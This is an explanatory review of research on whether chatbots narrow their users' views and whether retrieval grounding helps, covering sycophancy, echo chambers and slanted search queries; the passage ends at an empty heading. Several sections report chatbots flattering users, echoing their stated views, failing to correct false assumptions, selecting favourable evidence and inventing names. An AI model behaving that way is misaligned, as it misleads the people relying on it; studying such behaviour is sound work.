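# Does conversational AI narrow its users' perspectives, and does grounding it in outside sources help?

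## What it means for a chatbot to narrow a perspective

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that answers questions in dialogue. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it is given. People ask chatbots about money, health, legal trouble, work and politics. ChatGPT alone had reached one billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026).

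A chatbot typically gives one answer, while a search engine gives a list of pages. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of agency for the user. The answer can also favour what the user already thinks; researchers call a model's unwarranted agreement or flattery sycophancy. Someone who gets most of their information this way might see less of a subject than before. Whether that happens, and whether grounding answers in outside documents helps, depends a good deal on how one defines and measures "less".

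### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the user's question and the answer so far. The software picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, first on documents and later on examples and ratings of good answers. The parameters stay fixed after training. A conversation is a closed dialogue if it draws only on the user's words and what the model learned in training.

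Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, list the drawbacks of using a model that relies only on what it learned in training. That knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and it cannot cover yesterday's news or a company's private files. Such models produce made-up answers, and even when an answer is right, they cannot point to the passage that supports it.

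The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents when a user asks a question, without changing the model itself. Suppose a user asks whether her three coffees a day are bad for her heart. A RAG system would typically answer in four steps.

1. It rewrites the query. A chatty question makes a poor search term, so a language model restates it ("coffee consumption cardiovascular risk") or splits it into smaller questions. Some systems have the model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that, on the reasoning that documents look more like answers than like questions.
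2. It retrieves documents, from the web or from a prepared collection. Keyword search matches exact words; it handles names and rare terms well but misses paraphrase. Dense retrieval converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers lie closest to the query's, so that "heart attack" can find "myocardial infarction". Many systems run both.
3. It selects passages. The first search brings back a good deal that is repetitive or off the point, and models make poor use of very long inputs. A further program therefore reorders the candidates and drops the weak ones.
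4. It writes the answer. The software pastes the surviving passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model generates text token by token as before, now usually with citations.

Views can enter or drop out at any of these points. Tang and colleagues warn that the search will match text the model made up during rewriting, whether or not the documents support it. They also point out that evaluating only the final answer cannot show whether the system failed to find a piece of evidence or found it and didn't use it. In newer "agentic" systems, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for, and how many times, so the designer doesn't fix the order of the steps in advance.

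### Selective exposure, echo chambers and filter bubbles

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied selective exposure, the tendency to seek or choose information that fits what one already believes. In the standard laboratory test, participants state an opinion and then pick articles from a list of titles, half of which agree with that opinion (consonant items) and half of which oppose it (dissonant items). Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled such studies and found a moderate preference for consonant items, d = 0.36, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The preference reversed when the opposing material was useful for something participants had to do, such as prepare for a debate.

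Confirmation bias involves more than choosing what to read. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) distinguish a bias in asking, where people frame questions so that a correct answer will tend to support what they already believe, from a bias in attention, where people see evidence on both sides but focus on the evidence they like. Broader search results can compensate for a one-sided question, but they do little for readers who skip the evidence they dislike.

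An echo chamber covers someone's whole information environment. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* follows the communication scholars Jamieson and Cappella in defining it as an enclosed media space that can magnify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. People can build one through their own choices. A filter bubble, the activist Eli Pariser's term, is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce by personalising what each user sees, without the user actively choosing it.

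Researchers disagree about how common either of them is. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies of social media, of which 76 supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Researchers who map who interacts with whom on a platform tend to find like-minded clusters, while those who ask about all of a person's media, including television and newspapers, mostly do not. The Reuters Institute reviewers cite estimates that six to eight per cent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers, and they conclude that search engines and social media generally make news use slightly more diverse. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) found small and inconsistent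 partisan differences in the search results people saw, although strong partisans engaged with more news from their own side.

A chatbot fits neither term neatly, because the user's choice of question and the system's adaptation to the user both shape the same few paragraphs.

### One person's view and everybody's views

Complaints about narrowing often conflate a problem for individuals with a problem for populations. Individual narrowing happens when a person encounters a smaller range of views than before, or becomes more certain of their own view without better evidence. Homogenisation happens when many people receive the same few claims or opinions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate harms but traces both to the same design choice, a single authoritative voice that delivers a finished answer.

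Individual narrowing and homogenisation can change in opposite directions. Suppose five people's opinions on immigration sit at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 on a ten-point scale. Each talks to the same chatbot, which sets out the case for a middle position, and each moves halfway towards 5. The person who started at 0 has heard arguments that were new to him and is now at 2.5, so his individual narrowing has decreased. But homogenisation has increased, because the group's opinions now range from 2.5 to 7.5 instead of 0 to 10, and all five people have taken in the same arguments.

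Real chatbots may be doing something like this. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to test the most widely used chatbots. He found that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, in the trade publication MediaCat, attributes this partly to training, which makes the chatbots' answers cluster around broadly mainstream interpretations.

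Homogenisation is not always harmful. In the experiments behind *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system. In one experiment, the drop in belief exceeded a control group's by about 9 points among participants with low trust in generative AI and about 12 points among those with high trust. Counting distinct opinions would show this as a decline in diversity, but few people would mind. The harm is easier to see where reasonable people disagree, or where the common answer is wrong.

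A chatbot can also narrow what each user hears while the population as a whole still hears as many views as before. In *AI Pandering*, language models played users of various political leanings and talked to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots converged on the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different personas. Real users who got the same treatment would each hear their own view back. Because the users here were simulated, the study shows what chatbots write but not how it affects anyone's beliefs.

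### What researchers measure

Nobody observes narrowing directly. Researchers pick something they can count or ask about, and the choices fall into five broad kinds.

| Measure | How researchers take it | What would suggest narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Rate how far each query presumes one side | Users mostly ask for support for their own view |
| Content seen | Count arguments or sources for and against the user's view | Consonant material crowds out dissonant material |
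| Attitudes | Record opinions or choices, with and without the chatbot | People move further the way they already leaned |
| Certainty | Ask people how confident they are | Confidence rises without better evidence |
| Variety of claims (epistemic diversity) | Collect many answers and count the distinct claims | The same few claims keep coming back |

These measures can conflict, sometimes sharply. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants decision tasks drawn from a set of 30, which ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system or did not, and then decided. The chatbot voiced 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, so the conversations were one-sided in content. Yet participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than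 they did without a chatbot. Participants also became more confident. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy rose too, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of what might look like narrowing was presumably justified confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still take in the information that comes with it.

Balanced content can also fail to produce balanced beliefs. Leung and Urminsky showed people ChatGPT replies to slanted questions. Although the replies acknowledged the opposing viewpoint, readers' beliefs still differed in the direction of the question's slant.

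Behaviour can also change while beliefs stay the same. In the web search experiment reported in *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, some participants with low scores on a health literacy scale spent less time on the results page than a neutral group and opened fewer pages that contradicted their prior belief. Their beliefs hardly changed during the task. This is not very surprising, because one search has little influence compared with years of habit, and a person who already holds a view firmly can't come to hold it much more firmly. The experiment therefore shows narrowing if it is measured by clicks, but not if it is measured by changes in belief.

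Variety of claims can't be judged from a single conversation. If ten million readers get the same three positions, the range of claims in circulation may shrink, even if each answer presents those positions fairly and leaves its reader better informed.

### Narrower than what

Whether a chatbot narrows a user's perspective depends on what it is compared with. Studies may compare it with a search engine, a social media feed, another person, or no information at all, and each comparison answers a different practical question. A search engine is the right comparison for someone who now uses a chatbot instead of searching the web, while no information is the right one for someone who would otherwise have relied on a hunch. A chatbot may well broaden a user's perspective compared with a friend who shares their politics, but it may not compared with an office full of people who disagree.

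The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of their chatbot that they had instructed to be more sycophantic. As critics fear, it left people with opposite leanings further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but not detectably further apart than no chatbot. An experimenter who tested only the two chatbots could have concluded that sycophantic AI divides its users, and would have missed that the ordinary version brought them together. The comparison with no chatbot also contradicted most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% of whom had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

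Researchers have debated the same question about search engines. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared visits to news sites through Google Search with other visits, and calculated how much the politics of each site's visitors varied, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 through Google and 2.92 without it, so the visitors who came through Google were more politically mixed on average. This describes the readership of a site, not how many kinds of site any one reader visits. Google has since served as the baseline for judging a chatbot. *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) gave one group ChatGPT and a control group Google, and set both the same factual question.

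### The aims of grounding

Grounding means tying an answer to outside documents that the user could check, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers want it mainly for accuracy, since retrieved text can correct what the model learned wrongly and supply what it never learned. They also want people to be able to verify answers. Citation faithfulness means that a cited source supports the sentence it is attached to, which readers can check by opening the source.

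Neither aim does much on its own to reduce narrowing. An answer to the coffee question could cite six sound studies, report them all correctly, and still mention only the benefits. Reducing narrowing would take independent evidence, meaning evidence that enters the conversation for some reason other than the user's existing opinion. In a closed dialogue, the user's own words are the only new material, whereas a document written by someone else for another purpose can contradict them.

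RAG does not guarantee this independence, because its search starts from what the user typed. When Leung and Urminsky had people search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", the two groups ended up with different beliefs about it.

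## How the wording of a question tilts the answer

Outside a laboratory, people choose their own search terms, partly based on what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky studied Google searches made between the November 2020 US presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration. The higher a state's Republican vote, the more its residents searched for "Trump won" or "Trump win" rather than "Biden won" or "Biden win" (r = 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

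A directional query, such as "Trump won", presumes a side. Leung and Urminsky argue that such queries help people keep their existing beliefs. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her searches for "caffeine health risks". The search engine is designed to return the most relevant pages, so she gets pages about risks and still believes what she suspected. This doesn't require personalisation, since a stranger who typed the same words would get much the same results. Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect and tested it in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

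### How much beliefs shape questions

In Study 1a, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote the Google search term they would use for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of every term from 1 to 7, for example from health risks to health benefits. On all six topics, the terms leaned weakly towards their writers' beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. In Study 1b, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was higher, at 0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that belief accounted for roughly 2 to 12% of the variation in direction.

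Most search terms were not directional, even though Leung and Urminsky counted a term as directional if its rating differed at all from the midpoint. The directional share ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. They found a similar pattern on Google, where 26% of the 73 caffeine-related terms searched at least 1,000 times a month were directional.

The slant seems to be mostly unintentional, and people who don't notice it have no reason to correct it. Only 8% of the participants in Study 1b said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely lowered the correlation, to 0.31. The true share is probably higher, because some people won't recognise or admit such a motive.

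### How much questions shape beliefs

To separate the effect of a slanted question from that of the belief behind it, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches on a topic (Studies 2a to 2f). The two groups would therefore have started with similar beliefs on average, but afterwards their beliefs differed on all six topics.

| Topic | Self-chosen terms with a direction (Study 1a) | Correlation of term with prior belief (Study 1a) | Gap in beliefs after opposite searches, in standard deviations (Studies 2a to 2f) |
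|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

People told to search for "caffeine health benefits" might guess what the experimenters hoped to hear. To test this, Leung and Urminsky told another 251 people that they were looking at results for benefits, for risks or for both, but showed everyone the same page. The groups' beliefs did not differ. In Study 2g, participants typed their own queries about a food they had chosen, and a custom search engine secretly showed them results for either its benefits or its risks. Those who saw the benefits ended up more favourable (4.30 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale). Both groups found their results about equally useful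 and relevant, so nothing seems to have alerted them that the results covered only one side.

The ChatGPT replies mentioned earlier come from Study 3, in which 774 participants read a GPT-3.5 answer to one of two opposite queries. The answer on caffeine's benefits, for instance, also included warnings about insomnia and muscle tremors. Despite such caveats, people who read answers to opposite queries about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

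The effect can extend to behaviour too. In Study 5, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

These effects are fairly large, but they come from pushing people to opposite ends of a topic. Most people would have typed something in between on their own.

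### Biased questions and biased reading

Study 4 came closer to ordinary use. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people what they thought about caffeine and had them write a search term. Some then searched with their own term, while the others all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, each extra point of prior belief was associated with 0.64 extra points of belief after the search. The figure was 0.55 among those given the balanced term, so the balanced search somewhat weakened the link between prior and later belief. But the direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Most of the persistence had other causes, perhaps including that people reasonably saw a single page of search results as a weak reason to change their minds.

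Broader results can make up for a one-sided question, as they partly did here, but they can't make up for selective reading. Leung and Urminsky cite a classic experiment in which people read mixed evidence on capital punishment and mostly took in the evidence that suited them. They concede that broadening may do less on polarised political topics, where people have stronger motives to resist. On less polarised topics, their later studies found that broadening the results worked better than asking users to correct for their own slant.

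Attention also varies between readers. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, participants with low health literacy scores opened fewer pages that contradicted them, but high scorers in the same experimental group spent longer on the results page, clicked further down it and opened contradicting pages more often than the neutral group.

People who search online to confirm a false belief can end up believing it less. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021) reports an experiment in which people were given different goals for an online search about a piece of misinformation. Belief in the misinformation fell on average whatever the goal, and it fell most among people who were inclined to believe it and whose goal was to confirm what they thought. Their belief had further to fall because it started higher. Another likely reason is that pages about a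 well-known falsehood often debunk it, so even a slanted search turns up corrections. The narrow search effect can occur only on topics where opposite queries lead to different material.

### Whether newer models correct a false assumption

A chatbot can, in principle, point out that a question rests on a mistake. It also gets more information about a user's assumptions than a search engine does, because people type fuller questions into it.

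Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested the effect of wording with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question, through a tentative belief, to a demand for a supporting article with citations. In December 2025, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, failed to challenge between 26 and 42% of the false claims. These models included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the strongest phrasing the range was 37 to 70%, which somewhat overstates their tendency to agree, because a model that writes a supportive article on demand is partly following instructions. But agreement increased with the strength of the phrasing for both true and false claims, which suggests that the models were responding to the user's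 confidence as well as to the facts.

Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. It also made their answers more decisive, so the remaining mistakes sounded more certain. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. They found that in 43% of these responses the model had selected favourable evidence, omitted contrary evidence or misstated facts. This is close to what psychologists call confirmation bias, except that the belief came from the user.

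NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, runs a smaller but more realistic test. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* defines a "leading prompt" as one that assumes a false claim is true and asks for more details. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports the company's results for voice chatbots on 20 false claims. ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated 5% of the claims when asked neutral questions. The overall totals imply that leading questions raised this to about 10% for ChatGPT and 20% for Gemini. When the tester openly asked for a script containing the falsehood, the rates were 50% and 45%. With only 20 claims, however, ChatGPT's increase from 5% to 10% is a difference of one answer.

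Larger models seem to resist slanted wording better. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of the same multiple-choice problems in law, finance and medicine. In one problem, a man wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model must decide what kind of legal question he has. The correct category is "courts", but a slanted version asks whether this is a "consumer" question. Across nine models, accuracy on neutral versions was 55 to 62%. When the question named a wrong option, accuracy was 34% for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 61% for one with 70 billion. The larger model also gained less when the question named the right option (67%, against 84% for the smaller one), so it was less responsive to the wording in both directions. Kim and colleagues tested only models whose parameters are public, and none had more than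 70 billion parameters.

### Slanted questions with no false assumption

Many slanted questions contain no error to correct. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested chatbots connected to web search on 168 slanted questions from a debate website. An answer with even one statement on each side did not count as one-sided, yet GPT-5 with web search gave one-sided answers 69.7% of the time. In its "deep research" mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, the figure was 54.7%, even though the reports averaged 142 statements. The answers to "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?" each supported the position in the question.

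OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, reached a much more favorable conclusion two months later. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of 100 political and cultural topics, each with five questions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers. The company's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. Slanted questions are rare in ChatGPT's traffic, so that figure is little evidence of how the chatbot handles them.

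The two results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI left web search out of its test, and its grading rules penalise uneven coverage only if the user hasn't asked for a one-sided explanation. A question that begins "why should we ban" arguably asks for one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues treat a one-sided answer to such a question as a failure anyway. Their standard seems better for judging whether chatbots narrow views, because few of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they were trying to confirm a belief. But they count an answer as one-sided whichever side it takes, so the percentages alone don't show how often the chatbots took the side the question favoured.

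Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured the direction of the pull. They added opposite hints to the same question, such as "I think maybe it's A" and "I think it's not A", and compared how often a model gave answer A. Their score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

S = log₁₀ (share of A answers when the hint favours A ÷ share of A answers when the hint opposes A)

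A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means it made answer A ten times as common. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, the average scores for six models ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a ratio of about 1.3, to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, a ratio of about 3.3. Hints that expressed certainty generally had a larger effect than tentative ones. Commands had the most consistent effect, and hints phrased as questions usually had a smaller effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate topics, where it leaned slightly against the user. The models had to answer in one word and could not say "it depends", so the scores may not apply to ordinary conversation.

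Bhalla and Gligorić also tried two fixes. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Giving them ten worked examples brought the score close to zero for most models. Each example considered what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite.

Supplying documents keeps the evidence the same however the user asks, but the wording can still change a model's conclusions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, identical summaries of clinical trials and asked opposite questions about them, such as how effective or how ineffective a treatment is. A model's conclusions agreed 72.0% of the time when it was asked opposite questions, and 76.2% of the time when it was asked the same positive question twice. Opposite wording therefore added about four percentage points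 of disagreement to the roughly 24 points that occurred anyway. In conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, it added nearly eight.

Yun and colleagues picked the documents themselves, but a chatbot that runs its own search may also find different documents when the question is worded differently. Some systems rewrite the question before searching. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing change "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did not do this consistently, and users who asked it opposite questions about caffeine still ended up with different beliefs.

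## Chatbots compared with search engines

Search engines and chatbots both give slanted answers to slanted questions. Switching to a chatbot could still narrow people's views if they word their questions differently or read less once they have an answer. Researchers have tested this by giving the same task to people using a chatbot and people using a search engine. Some experiments found that chatbot users asked more one-sided questions or learned less, while others found no difference.

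### How people question a chatbot

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports the experiment that started this line of work. In it, 115 Americans researched universal health care, student loan forgiveness, or federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Participants rated their opinion on a six-point scale with no midpoint, made at least three queries, wrote a short essay, and rated their opinion again. Forty used a search engine that listed articles. The rest used a chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and about half of them got answers with links to the sources.

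All the systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Sharma and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to answer neutrally from the passages it retrieved. Because the material was balanced, any narrowing would have to come from how people used the tool.

Two researchers who didn't know which tool a participant had used classified the queries. They then calculated

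confirmatory querying = (consonant queries − dissonant queries) ÷ all queries

A question about the benefits of funding sanctuary cities is consonant for someone who supports funding them. If she makes three consonant queries and two dissonant ones, her score is (3 − 2) ÷ 5, or 20%. Equal numbers of each give a score of 0.

| Average result in Study 1 | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
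|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Opinion change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with a consonant article (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Extra trust in a consonant article (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15% means roughly one extra consonant query for every two people. Most queries took no side, much as Leung and Urminsky found with search terms.

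Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express more of their opinions when they write in full sentences, and perhaps also because a chat feels like a social exchange. One participant told the chatbot that American colleges were overpriced and greedy, then asked whether that wasn't the real issue. But the study's search engine may also have discouraged such questions. It matched words by their sound, while the chatbot's retrieval matched passages by meaning, so a long, opinionated sentence would probably have given poor search results. A commercial search engine handles full sentences much better.

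The measure also leaves out clicks, a choice that only search engine users had. They opened an average of 4.48 articles that agreed with their views and 3.28 that disagreed. Applying the same formula to those clicks, without neutral articles, gives about 15%, the same as the chatbot users' score for queries. Chatbot users had no list to pick from, although they spent longer on answers that agreed with them (117 seconds, against 79 for answers that disagreed). Counting only queries therefore exaggerates the difference between the tools, because search engine users were selective too, but at a later step.

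### What the slanted questions did to opinions

The chatbot users' opinions did not move further in the direction they already leaned, and their essays were no more one-sided. Sharma and colleagues attribute the essay result to a neutral chatbot giving fairly balanced answers even to slanted questions.

The groups did differ in how they responded to two new articles they read afterwards, one supporting their views and one opposing them. All groups agreed more with the supporting article, but the gap was more than twice as large among chatbot users. This is the experiment's strongest result statistically (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about twice in a thousand experiments). It is puzzling because the same people showed no difference in their opinions or essays. One possible explanation, which the experiment can't confirm, is that the opposing article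 seemed less unfamiliar to search engine users because they had just read whole articles by people they disagreed with, while chatbot users had read summaries.

The links made no detectable difference to the questions people asked or to their opinions. Both versions of the chatbot retrieved passages from the same documents, so the comparison tested the effect of showing sources, not of grounding. Sharma and colleagues did not test a chatbot that answered from its training alone.

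### A chatbot that takes sides

In Study 2, Sharma and colleagues made the chatbot one-sided by removing the documents for one side, keeping the neutral ones, and instructing GPT-4 to favour the remaining side. They gave 73 new participants a version that favoured their opinion and 75 a version that opposed it. They reused the 75 chatbot users from Study 1 as the neutral group, bringing the number analysed to 223. This is a weakness because the neutral group took part at a different time, and any difference between the two rounds of recruitment could affect the results.

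| Average result in Study 2 | Consonant chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Dissonant chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Opinion change towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with a consonant article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

With the consonant chatbot, the surplus of consonant queries rose from about half a query per person to about one and a half. Part of the reason may be that people follow up a one-sided answer with a one-sided question. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. Opinions moved by about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral group fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

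The dissonant chatbot hardly changed what people asked, but it seemed to affect what they wrote. Their essays included more of the other side's arguments, although this result was also of borderline significance.

Participants also noticed bias against them more readily than bias in their favour. On a scale where 3 meant neutral, they rated the dissonant chatbot 2.64, clearly lower than the neutral chatbot's 3.05. They rated the consonant chatbot 3.28, which was not significantly different from neutral. People who don't notice that a chatbot is biased in their favour have little reason to discount what it tells them.

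### Whether chatbot users learn fewer arguments

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected chatbots to do worse. They preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They assigned 194 people to a chatbot running GPT-5 mini or to a search engine that used results from Brave, a search company. The topics were old debates about whether to ban bottled water, whether students should wear uniforms, whether more people should become vegetarian, and whether social media is good for society. Participants listed arguments for and against, researched the topic for as long as they liked, listed arguments again and explained their position.

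Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search engine users with 2.58. Their explanations were graded out of 4 for critical reasoning, which covered coherence and the number of perspectives mentioned. Chatbot users scored 2.82 and search engine users 2.85. Neither difference was significant. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the same opinion, and 16% of chatbot users and 18% of search engine users moved further towards their own side.

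Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues calculated beforehand that 202 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect (f = 0.25). With two groups, that is a difference of half a standard deviation, or roughly one new argument per person in these data. Their reported standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 fewer new arguments with the chatbot to about 0.8 more. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but chatbot users could have learned up to about 15% fewer new arguments.

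A bigger limitation is that Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues counted new arguments on both sides together, so a vegetarian who learned three more reasons to be vegetarian scored the same as one who learned three reasons against it. They also counted people's prompts without reporting how slanted the prompts were. Their result is therefore compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding about slanted questions.

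The study also has smaller limitations. The researchers had preregistered a plan to subtract the number of arguments participants listed before from the number they listed afterwards, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. GPT-5 mini, which also ran the chatbot, did most of the scoring, although its scores closely matched those of a researcher who rescored 20 responses. Of the participants, 70% lived in sub-Saharan Africa, while everyone in Sharma and colleagues' experiments came from the United States.

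### Depth of learning

Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They concluded that people who learn from a chatbot's summary develop shallower knowledge than people who learn from web links.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. ChatGPT users spent less time learning, even though participants could use their tool as much as they wanted (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). ChatGPT users also reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice.

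Across the experiments, the advice people wrote after reading summaries was shorter, less original and more alike from one person to the next, a form of homogenisation that appears in users' own writing. In a further test, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing which tool its writer had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the raters found the advice based on chatbots less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

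Melumad and Yun also tested whether ChatGPT led to shallower learning only because it supplied less information than Google. In one experiment, 1,979 people typed one query each and then saw the same information regardless of their query, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, the summary Google places above its links, so that both groups used the same company's product. The summaries led to shallower learning in both experiments, so the format itself seems to matter. Melumad and Yun argue that comparing sources and working out how they fit together produces deeper knowledge, and people who receive a finished summary don't have to do this work.

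Adding live links to the chatbot's answers did not remove the effect. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four people clicked on a link.

*Search or Chat?* may have found no such loss because its chatbot users spent longer on their research, about eight minutes compared with five and a half for search engine users. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less time than their search engine users. If shallow learning comes from stopping early, it shouldn't appear in people who keep reading. The participants in *Search or Chat?* had also just listed arguments for and against, and may have expected to do so again. Melumad and Yun had over a thousand people in a single experiment, so they could detect effects too small to show up among the 194 in *Search or Chat?*.

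Melumad and Yun's results are better evidence about homogenisation than about people hearing their own opinions repeated, because few people have opinions about vegetable gardens that they want to defend. Participants were also paid the same however good their advice was, and people with a real garden to plant might try harder.

### One answer or many pages

Google's users may learn more partly because they have to read several pages. The early experiment behind the "Chat-Chamber" effect found an extreme difference between the two groups. Jacob and colleagues asked 50 people in India and 64 in Ireland to find out about openly LGBTQIA+ politicians, using either Google or ChatGPT-3.5. One question in India was whether and when the country had elected its first openly LGBTQIA+ state legislator. ChatGPT gave the right answer to 3 of its 25 users, while 24 of the 25 people using Google found it.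 Of the 22 wrong answers, 16 said that India had never elected such a person and 6 contained invented names.

In 23 follow-up interviews, ChatGPT users tended to describe its answers as convincing and saw little need to check them. Google users complained about having to open and compare multiple websites, and several said they had checked their answers. Jacob and colleagues define the Chat-Chamber effect as users accepting, without checking, false information that fits what they already believe.

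The experiment supports only part of that definition. ChatGPT-3.5 was often wrong, and the interviews suggest that people trusted it, but Jacob and colleagues did not measure participants' beliefs before they used the chatbot. More than half of the interviewees called themselves liberal, and it isn't clear that they wanted to hear "India has never elected one." The study also measured factual accuracy, so it can't show whether anyone saw a narrower range of views. It is now mostly of historical interest, because ChatGPT-3.5 answered from its training alone, and a chatbot that searches the web could look these names up.

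### Narrow searches outside politics

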